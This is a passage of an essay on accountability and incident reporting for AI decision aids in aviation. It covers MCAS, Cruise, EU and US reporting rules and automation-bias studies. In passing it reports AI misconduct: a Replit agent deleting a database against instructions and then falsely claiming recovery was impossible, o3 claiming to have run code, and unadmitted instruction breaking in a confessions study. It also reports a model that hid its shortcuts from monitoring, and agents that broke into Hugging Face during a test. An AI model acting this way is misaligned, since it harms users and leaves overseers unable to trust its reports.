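Denney and Pai developed a way to automatically insert a formal tool's output, and the reasoning behind it, into an assurance case, and tried it on the autopilot software of an unmanned aircraft. They argue that people can better judge whether evidence suits a claim when the reasoning is explicit. In the table, the proof in the first row assumes that the weather reports are current, so a reader would look for evidence of that in the second row. If nobody had tested the planner with late reports, the second row would have no evidence, and an assessor could have asked about the missing evidence before the diversion.

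An assurance case can justify relying on a system without justifying each decision it makes. Suppose the evidence shows that at most one proposal in 1,000 rests on a bad reason. Five of 5,000 proposed diversions could then be unjustified even if the case is sound. The case gives the pilot a reason to accept a proposal, but it contains nothing about the wind at A that afternoon. A manufacturer therefore cannot answer questions about the diversion by pointing out that a regulator approved the planner.

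However, a single decision can undermine the case. The diversion shows that the claim in the second row is false, so the regulator would have good reason to reopen that part of the case even though the flight ended safely.

### Is this more than anyone asks of a human crew?

The Cambridge working group that ranked debriefing low asked why anyone should hold the machine to a higher standard than human crews. The objection is fair, because nobody runs a model checker on a pilot or compares a captain's stated confidence with the results of hundreds of decisions. A captain's account of why one option seemed best may also be incomplete, much like a language model's. Webster and colleagues point out that the manufacturer of a crewed aircraft doesn't have to certify the pilot, because regulators assume that a qualified crew will fly it.

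But regulators have grounds for that assumption. Pilots train for years and must pass tests to get a licence and to keep it. In flight, a colleague can ask how old a weather report is, and an investigator can later ask why nobody opened the newer one. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, note that even unmanned aircraft need a qualified operator who makes the decisions and is responsible for safety. They found no clear path for certifying a machine to make those decisions, and proposed a preliminary path for certifying one to choose a landing site, which is similar to the diversion planner's task.

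Passing a pilot's test would not be enough to show that the planner's decisions are justified. An examiner can test a pilot on a few diversions because a person who handles those well will usually handle similar ones well. A program could pass 50 test diversions and fail the next because a weather report had an unusual format. A fault in version 4.2 of the planner would also affect every aircraft that carries it, rather than only one pilot's flights.

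These differences justify asking for more evidence from the machine, and that evidence is also easier to get. Engineers can run a planner through 100,000 diversions, stop it halfway through a decision, or repeat a decision with a single report changed, none of which is possible with a pilot. However, the differences do not justify judging the decision itself more strictly. A captain who ruled out A because of a 50-minute-old report, with a newer one on board, would be no more justified than the planner was.

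## What must be reported, to whom and when?

The pilot on the invented flight saw nothing to report, so the evidence of a fault would stay in the log until someone looked for it. A report has to reach people who can act on it while there is still time. Sherwood Jones expected each level of command to need a different explanation, and their reports differ too.

| Recipient | When | What the report must contain | Who writes it |
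|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Within seconds | The proposal, the deciding figure and its age, and anything the program could not do | The program, in wording its designers chose |
| Airline or command chain | After the flight | The decision, the evidence used and unused, and the crew's response | The program drafts it; crew and analysts complete it |
| Authority | Within hours or days | What happened, to which aircraft, and how serious it could have been | A pilot, an engineer or a company |
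| Public | Within a year or so | Numbers, trends and action taken | The authority |

### The crew, within seconds

The screen on the invented flight showed "Divert to B, crosswind at A above limit". A better message would have been "Crosswind at A 38 knots, limit 35, observed 13:42", which is short enough to read at a glance. The crew also needs to know about unfinished work. If the planner had failed to fetch new weather data, its proposal should have included a warning that the weather was last updated at 14:02.

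A message this short makes sense only to a pilot who already knows what the program does, so crews must receive part of the report through manuals and training before the aircraft enters service. Boeing left this part out for MCAS, a function of the 737 MAX that could push the nose down without a pilot's command when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface much further.

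According to the US Department of Justice, two of Boeing's technical pilots concealed this change from the group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides what training pilots need. The group deleted MCAS from its report, and the manuals of US airlines then omitted it. In October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by then, so the omission cannot fully explain the crashes. The design also relied on a single sensor at a time.

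In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, while $1.77 billion went to airlines as compensation and $500 million to a fund for the relatives of those killed. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots in 2022. A judge dismissed the charge against the company in November 2025, after it reached a further agreement with prosecutors.

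Boeing had a commercial interest in how the FAA group saw MCAS, because a more powerful function might have meant expensive simulator training for its customers' pilots. The group depended on Boeing's description and had no routine way to notice that the aircraft had changed. The penalty came more than two years after the first crash, too late to help inform pilots. Sending the manufacturer's change records directly to the people who set the training would have been more useful. Each new software version of an electronic crew member should likewise prompt a check of whether training needs to change.

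### The airline or the commander, after the flight

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They stopped the nose-down movements by switching off the motor that drove the tail surface, and completed the flight. Indonesian investigators found that the crew had recorded the disagreeing speed and altitude readings in the maintenance log, but not the continuous stall warning or their use of the cut-out switches. The engineers worked on the symptoms in the entry, and the next crew had no warning of what it left out. The pilots who wrote the entry had never heard of MCAS, which would have made a full description harder.

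A report after the flight therefore shouldn't depend on the crew understanding what the program did. The program can draft the report from its log, listing its proposals, the information it did not use, its warnings and any tasks it left unfinished. The crew then adds what it saw, and a safety analyst checks the draft against the log. For the diversion, the draft might read: "The program rejected A based on a 50-minute-old report. It did not use a newer report that was on board. The crew accepted B after 40 seconds. The flight burned an extra 1,200 kg of fuel." A military commander would want the same facts, and would also want to know whether other aircraft due to fly the next day carry the same software.

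### The authority, within hours or days

In Europe, some events must be reported even if they cause no harm. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if uncorrected. Reporting is mandatory if the occurrence may represent a significant risk and belongs to one of the listed categories, which include fuel, weather and system malfunctions. EASA points to a separate 2015 regulation for the detailed list.

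The people who must report include the pilot in command and anyone who designs, manufactures, maintains or modifies aircraft or their equipment. They must report an occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Their organisation then has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the occurrence to inform the national authority, or EASA if EASA has approved the organisation.

Suppose an engineer at the planner's manufacturer finds the stale weather report at 09:00 on a Monday, three weeks after the flight. She has until 09:00 on Thursday to tell her employer. If she uses all of that time, the manufacturer has until 09:00 on Sunday to tell EASA. If the manufacturer identifies an actual or potential risk in its analysis, it must send the preliminary results within 30 days of her report and, in principle, the final results within three months.

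The pilot had no duty to report the fault that day because he did not know about it. People could disagree about whether the diversion carried a significant risk, since the aircraft landed with 400 kg of fuel above its reserve. If the risk was not significant, the engineer could still use the voluntary system, which accepts reports of anything the reporter sees as an actual or potential hazard. Airlines, manufacturers, national authorities and EASA must run such a system.

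The regulation defines a reporter as a "natural person", which excludes a machine. If the captain cannot report, the duty passes to the next crew member in the chain of command, so an electronic crew member would be skipped. A report must include at least the date, the location, a narrative, a risk classification, the aircraft's model and serial number, and the phase of flight, but it need not include the version of any software. Unless someone puts the version in the narrative, an analyst searching the European database could not easily find other flights with the same fault.

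American rules cover fewer events but require faster notice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) requires the operator to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents. The listed incidents include flight control malfunctions, in-flight fires, the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays, and landing on a taxiway, but not a diversion based on old weather information.

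The operator must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but for a listed incident only if the NTSB asks for one. Each crew member who is physically able must attach a statement of the facts "as they appear to him". The operator must also keep all records, internal documents and memoranda about the event until the NTSB says otherwise. These would include a planner's log, but the rules don't require the operator to point it out.

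### Why people report their own mistakes

A pilot who makes a mistake is often the only person who knows about it. Reporting it can help other crews, but the pilot risks a reprimand or the loss of their licence. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to TWA. The FAA then set up a confidential reporting scheme and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not be reporting to the body that could punish them.

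The European regulation protects reporters through a "just culture", in which people are not punished for acts or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training" but can still be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of what they report. Authorities may not use a report against staff in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, or prosecute an unintended breach of the law they learned of only through a report. National criminal law can override these protections, and victims can still sue.

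Denmark's experience suggests that such protection greatly increases reporting. After the country made reporting confidential and free of punishment in 2001, its air traffic service received 980 reports in a year, up from 15 the year before, according to the industry guide *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The Danish law also penalised people who failed to report, so protection may not explain the whole increase. In its evaluation of the European regulation, the European Commission found more and better reports, but also difficulties in applying the just culture rules.

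### What corresponds to just culture for a machine?

Protecting a planner from punishment would achieve nothing, because it has no licence to lose and no reason to hide its mistakes. But some programs learn from rewards and penalties, and penalising one for reporting a fault may teach it to stop reporting faults. In one small training run described in Google's 2026 account of developing Gemini 4 Argon, an accidental penalty on the written reasoning made a model mention shortcuts less often, but it did not take fewer. Developers can come closest to just culture by keeping the content of a program's fault reports out of its training rewards, or by rewarding only the reports' accuracy.

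The people who build the program can fear punishment. Just culture already covers the manufacturer's engineers, since they are among those who must report. Reporting a fault may also expose their company to lawsuits, grounded aircraft and lost sales. The regulation gives the company some reassurance, because authorities may not use occurrence reports to attribute blame or liability. A wider immunity would be hard to defend because, unlike a pilot's honest slip, which is over when the flight ends, a fault in the program remains on every aircraft until the manufacturer repairs it, and someone must be able to compel the repair.

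The sensible place for severe penalties is concealment. Suppose a repair would cost a manufacturer C, the penalty for hiding the fault is F, and the chance that someone else discovers it is p. If the manufacturer considers only money, it will report when

C < p × (C + F)

If a repair costs $40 million and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $360 million. If independent records raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show why access to the log can matter more than the size of the penalty.

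### Cruise: a report with the main fact missing

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met regulators. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, they planned to play the video without describing what it showed. They did not mention the dragging, and connection problems sometimes interrupted the video. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left it out. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that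 Cruise had set out to deceive them.

California's motor vehicle department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. The fines came later and were small, about $2.1 million in total: $112,500 from California's utilities commission, $1.5 million from NHTSA, and $500,000 in an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence an investigation. The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads within weeks and probably hurt the company much more than the fines did.

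Cruise's regulators received the video, but nobody told them which seconds mattered, so they did not get a usable report. A company that gave an investigator the planner's full log without mentioning the newer weather report would be doing much the same. A rule could require whoever files the report to state every movement or decision the system made between the first sign of danger and the end of the event, and to attach the recording as evidence. An independent reader would still have to check the statement against the recording.

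### Incidents with AI systems

Reporting rules for AI in general are newer. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California followed with SB 53, which covers the most powerful AI models and took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
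|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
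| California SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. They may send an incomplete report first. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence, much as the American duty to keep records does. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

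Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect yet. The amended Act delays the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Even then, Article 73 will not cover unmanned aircraft, road vehicles or marine equipment, because their own safety laws do. The Act does not list airliner cockpit assistants, and it excludes purely military systems. Aviation's occurrence rules will therefore remain the main source of reporting duties for electronic crew members.

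SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. For the company in the invented example, with a repair cost of $40 million, a $1 million fine would make reporting less expensive than concealment only if the chance of discovery was above 97 percent.

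Most of these definitions would exclude the diversion even if the laws applied to aircraft, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. Aviation reporting also covers events that could have caused harm, which are far more common than accidents and so give earlier warning.

An incident in July 2026 exposed this gap. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test. Arnold and Llerena argue that the case shows the need for better requirements to share information. OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required providers of the most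 capable of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the break-in reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, and it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems (MLex, 2026). Another is that no deadline covers odd behaviour without measurable harm. The wiki incident described in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* is an example. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but the incident did not clearly fit either category.

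Borrowing an idea from just culture, the Commission states in its template for reports on general-purpose models that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In November 2026 the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

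The rules also tend to be written for one failure in one system. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for this. In aviation, ten aircraft with the same stale crosswind figure might all divert to B and leave it short of parking space and fuel, even though each proposal to divert would look harmless in its own report.

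### The public, later

European countries must publish a safety review at least once a year, with anonymous totals, trends and the action they have taken. The invented diversion would appear there only as part of a total. Authorities may also publish individual reports without names, but they don't have to. Manufacturers, airlines and researchers can ask for more detail from the European database, but must use it only for safety.

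This secrecy protects reporters, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether an authority acted on a particular fault. California has chosen a similar compromise for AI, where from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents that developers report. The fullest public account of any one event is still the final report of a safety investigation, and investigators rarely write one for a flight that ends normally.

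### Should the agent file its own report?

EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage incidents and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. One option is for the agent to report on itself. It can write a report within seconds, and at Level 3 there may be no pilot to write one, but agents have a poor record of describing their own work accurately.

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database while it was under his instructions to change nothing. It then reported that he could not restore the data, but he tried and it worked. The false report could have done him more harm than the deletion. Earlier that year the research group Transluce had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model, which claimed to have run code on a laptop although it had no way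 to run code. Such cases show that false reports happen, but not how often.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. A grader rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the answer, which is similar to just culture. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases on average.

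That is 44 cases in every 1,000, but the share of failures that went unreported could be much higher. If the model had broken its instructions in 200 of the 1,000 cases, it would have failed to report 22 percent of them. An airline should ask a supplier what share of failures the agent doesn't report, including for work it left unfinished, because a safety office needs to know how many failures will be missing from its records.

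Even an honest agent cannot report a mistake it has not detected. The planner on the invented flight would have reported that it had checked the crosswind, found it above the limit and completed its task. A separate program could have caught the fault by comparing the times of the weather reports on board with the time of the planner's snapshot and reporting any mismatch.

The agent's own account is still worth collecting to set beside the log, like the statement each crew member gives the NTSB. The decision to send a report should not depend on this account, but can be based on fixed triggers such as a diversion, a rejected proposal, an unfinished task or a mismatch in the data. A named person at the airline or the manufacturer should then check and sign the report, because the law recognises only people as reporters and only they can answer the authority's follow-up questions.

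## Do explanations help human crews catch the agent's errors?

The crew is the only forum that can change a decision during the flight, but it has to question the agent in time. On the invented flight, the pilot accepted airport B 40 seconds after the proposal appeared. But he had more than six minutes to open the weather page, because landing at B would leave 400 kg of fuel above the reserve and the engines burned 60 kg a minute.

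A good explanation might have prompted him to do so. It might also have made the proposal more convincing, because a crosswind of 38 knots is a sound reason to reject A if the figure is current. Researchers can separate the two effects by counting how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice, though only the second count measures error-catching. Many studies also ask people how much they trust or like the agent, and those ratings can rise while error-catching gets worse.

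### What EASA expects of an explanation

EASA uses the term "operational explainability" for giving users understandable information, during use, about how a system reached its result. In the second issue of its Concept Paper, EASA asks for special explanations once a system helps with decisions, such as an assistant that proposes the best diversion, but not when AI only improves the information a pilot sees. The agency proposes five attributes that designers and assessors can check.

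| Attribute | What the designer should ensure | On the invented flight |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The explanation is clear and unambiguous | The pilot can see that 38 knots is the crosswind at A |
| Relevance | The user can judge from it whether the decision is appropriate | It includes the source and time of the crosswind figure |
| Level of abstraction | The amount of detail suits the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust | One line during a busy descent, a full comparison in a quiet cruise |
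| Timeliness | It arrives when the user needs it, with more detail on request | It appears before the aircraft turns towards B |
| Validity | The explanation is valid | The crosswind really was the reason the planner rejected A |

EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives for the first four attributes, but none for validity. This omission is serious because an explanation can be clear, relevant, brief and prompt but still false. Both a language model's stated reasons and the output of an attribution method may have this fault.

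EASA's list of what a relevant explanation could contain includes the system's goal, its reasoning, any trade-offs and its sources of data. Its example is two pilots who need to know that they are using the same source of weather information. The list does not include the age of the data. On the invented flight, the pilot and the planner could have used the same source and still had different crosswinds for A if one of them had older data.

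EASA warns that explanations do not always raise trust. If a system explains that it is malfunctioning, the user should trust it less, which helps in catching errors. EASA's advice on how much detail to give is riskier, because it suggests that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations. Those users may also be the least likely to examine the alternatives for themselves.

EASA sees no need for, or benefit from, real-time explanations in time-critical situations. This is sensible if a pilot has seconds to avoid a collision, but it means that the crew cannot hold the agent to account for that decision until the situation is over. Until then, pilots have to rely on what they learned in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability". An experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* suggests that this can help. People who were told in advance which features of a collision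 problem an aid used followed its advice more and performed better.

### What, why and what next

Most experiments on this question build on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews the model and the first five studies of its kind. The model divides what an agent should tell its operator into three levels, which are unrelated to EASA's levels of AI.

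- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its state, its goal and the action it proposes. On the invented flight, this would be "Divert to B".
- Level 2 covers why, including the constraints it considered: "Crosswind at A 38 knots, limit 35".
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain that is: "Land at B at 15:17 with 1,900 kg. Wind at A may have changed since 13:42".

The levels follow Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and then predict what will happen. Chen and colleagues accept that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this claim or examined whether time pressure weakens the benefits of explanations.

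### An experiment in which explanations worked

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. The participants also received messages, such as patrol reports and the commander's instructions. In three of every eight missions, outside information like this made Plan A wrong.

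Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in text and in a diagram. The third also pointed out uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table uses the results that Bhaskara reports.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
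|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76 percent | 55 percent |
| Plans and reasons | 87 percent | 67 percent |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainties | 89 percent | 81 percent |

Adding the reasons made people better at accepting right advice and at rejecting wrong advice, by a similar amount. Adding the uncertainties hardly changed how often they accepted right advice, but it made them much better at rejecting wrong advice. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been correct in 62.5 percent of missions. The participants were correct in about 68 percent with the plain display and 86 percent with the fullest one. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not increase by subjective or objective measures. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports that a similar study replicated the improvement in accuracy.

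This is good evidence that explanations can help people catch errors, but the conditions were favourable. The agent was wrong 37.5 percent of the time, so the participants had plenty of reason to stay alert. An airline would not accept a diversion assistant with that error rate, and a pilot might fly for years with a more accurate one before it made a serious mistake.

The agent's supporting information was also always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong, so participants could compare true reasons with a message the agent had not taken into account. On the invented flight, the agent's reason contained the stale figure, and no message drew the pilot's attention to the newer report. People may find it much harder to catch an error when the explanation repeats it.

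### When reasons make people agree

In a similar experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues, also covered in Bhaskara's review, people guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent suggested route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, than when it gave none. Most of this benefit disappeared when the display also showed how long ago the agent had received that information.

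That result complicates the example of the invented flight, where the pilot needed to know the age of the report. Wright and colleagues thought the extra information had made the situation more ambiguous. If the display gives only a time, the pilot has to work out whether an hour is too old, and may not bother in a busy cockpit. "Newer report available for A" would be easier to act on, but a designer would have to test that message too.

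Participants gave the lowest usability ratings to the display with reasons but no times, even though it had best protected them from accepting wrong suggestions. They also trusted the agent least with that display, but the differences in trust were small. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, trust in the agent's recommendations and error-catching were both highest with the fullest display. Trust ratings are therefore not a reliable measure of how well a display helps people catch errors.

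Later experiments show that explanations can improve decisions overall without helping people catch the agent's errors. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe two of their group's earlier studies in which fuller explanations made people more inclined to agree with an agent. People got better at telling right advice from wrong, but mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, fuller explanations led people to reject wrong advice less often.

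An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 75 are right and 25 wrong.

| | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 75 |
| With explanations | 71 of 75 | 14 of 25 | 85 |

The crews make ten more correct decisions with explanations, so a supplier could truthfully advertise an improvement. But the crews also accept 11 wrong proposals instead of ten. If wrongly rejecting a proposal wastes a few minutes and wrongly accepting one can cause an accident, the explanations may have made flying more dangerous. A regulator should therefore ask for the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

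Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem with very different tasks in their 2021 study *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school admission test questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of the human and the AI.

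Differences between the tasks may explain much of the difference in results. Mercado and colleagues' participants had separate information that could contradict the agent, and the fullest display showed them which assumptions were doubtful. Bansal's participants had only the text and their own judgement, so a plausible argument for a wrong answer was harder to refute. A pilot who consults an independent weather page is closer to the situation of Mercado's participants.

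People's beliefs about an agent's reliability also seem to affect whether explanations help them catch its errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, fuller explanations made people faster and more accurate overall but did not change how often they rejected wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues add that the explanations did help people reject wrong advice when they knew the agent was less reliable. When they knew it was highly reliable, they may not have examined the explanations closely enough, and the same could happen to crews using a good diversion assistant.

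One possible remedy is to give the crew information but no recommendation, and let them choose the airport. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in another unmanned-vehicle task in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. People seemed to examine the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation. But they decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation, and the extra information improved their decisions only when they also had one.

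### Does it help to show the agent's confidence?

If crews examine explanations too little, showing them when the agent is less confident might help them decide when to look harder. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions, half with a basic display and half with a fuller explanation. The agent's advice was right 75 percent of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the agent was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation.

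The fuller explanations made the students more accurate and faster. The confidence labels made no overall difference, with or without the fuller explanations, although the students did pay attention to them. When the agent was only somewhat confident, the students rejected more of its wrong advice, but also more of its right advice, and took longer to decide.

Pilots have reacted to confidence information in a similar way. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. The second experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* found no benefit from confidence estimates. Participants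 followed the aid less on harder problems, where they might have been expected to depend on it more.

A low confidence figure gives a pilot a reason for doubt but doesn't tell him what to check. On the invented flight, "42 percent confident" might have led the pilot to choose A, the right airport, without looking at the weather, and so for a poor reason. If he had instead read that the planner's confidence was low because its report on A was 50 minutes old, he would have known which page to open.

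### Making the human accountable

Changing what people have to answer for can also reduce automation bias. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows how large the bias can be. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target, watching gauges and pressing a button at points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the gauges and map, unlike the aid, were always right.

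The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Psychologists call such misses omission errors. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Following such an instruction is a commission error. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

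The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that 82 percent of its instructions were right, when 94 percent were. They still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid, so taking it away would have made their performance worse overall.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability with a similar task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They made students accountable for different parts of their work and counted both kinds of error. Students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In a thesis, Wilkins cites this as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that surprisingly little research covers people who work with automation.

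An airline that reviews its pilots mainly on fuel use and punctuality gives them little reason to spend two minutes checking a proposed diversion. They would have more reason to open the weather page if the airline also reviewed whether they checked the evidence for a proposal. The crew must know about this review before the flight, because learning of it afterwards can't change how carefully they read the screen.

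The evidence from professional pilots is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised "glass" cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other information and made fewer errors.

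Professional pilots already know that they will have to answer for a mistake, so being told so in an experiment may add little. The link between feeling accountable and checking is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. An airline therefore can't assume that a new rule making pilots responsible for the agent's proposals would improve their checking. Making the checks quick and including them in training could do more.

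### Digital assistants and smaller crews

Designers of aviation assistants have to apply this mixed evidence. The European project JARVIS is developing assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. In *Human-AI Teaming*, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop with 20 of the project's practitioners and warn that too much information can overwhelm users. They also describe an experiment in which people who found an AI easier to understand trusted it more and performed slightly better. Trust rose with ease of understanding whatever kind of explanation the AI gave, but a false explanation can also be easy to understand.

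The question becomes more pressing if airlines reduce the number of pilots. At present, one pilot can ask the other how old a weather report is. Kranich, Sen and Pötters surveyed 125 active, former and trainee pilots for *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (2026), and 101 rejected smaller crews. On a five-point scale, acceptance averaged 2.12 for leaving one pilot in the cockpit during the cruise while the other rests, and 1.59 for only one pilot on board. Many respondents stressed the value of pilots checking each other.

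Respondents who trusted automation more were more willing to accept smaller crews, but the correlation was only 0.32, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in acceptance. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether a single pilot with a digital assistant would catch fewer errors than two pilots. To find out, researchers would have to put both kinds of crew in a simulator, plant errors in the assistant's advice and count how many each crew rejected.

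A computer simulation at Pennsylvania State University suggests why even a diligent crew will miss some errors. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes the simulation, which modelled a day of drone deliveries with five aircraft and 60 flights. One aircraft had a failing battery and, if nobody noticed, would take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers tried several ways of dividing up the monitoring. None detected the fault perfectly, and detection depended on who had the information and when they checked it.

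The simulation shows that a check can fail because of its timing, however good the explanation is. It does not measure human attention, because no people took part. As tasks pile up, the person or program responsible may postpone a check until it is too late. A missed check usually goes unnoticed if nothing goes wrong, as on the invented flight. Neogi and colleagues note that airline crews follow procedures that explicitly require monitoring to prevent this, and suggest that new kinds of human-machine team may need similar procedures. For a diversion, the procedure could require the pilot to open the weather page before the software will accept a reply.

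Neogi and colleagues also argue that designers may have to stop counting the pilot as a safeguard if the pilot lacks the time, the awareness of the situation or the skill to respond. The pilot on the invented flight had the time and presumably the skill, but the screen did not show that the report was old. If the planner had set course for B by itself and given the pilot only ten seconds to object, showing the report's age would probably not have been enough. The designer would have had to make the planner check for a newer report before acting.

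## Who answers when an electronic crew member goes wrong?

On an aircraft, the pilot in command answers first. Under American regulations, that pilot "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the rule has stood unchanged for decades, and courts have consistently relied on it to assign liability.

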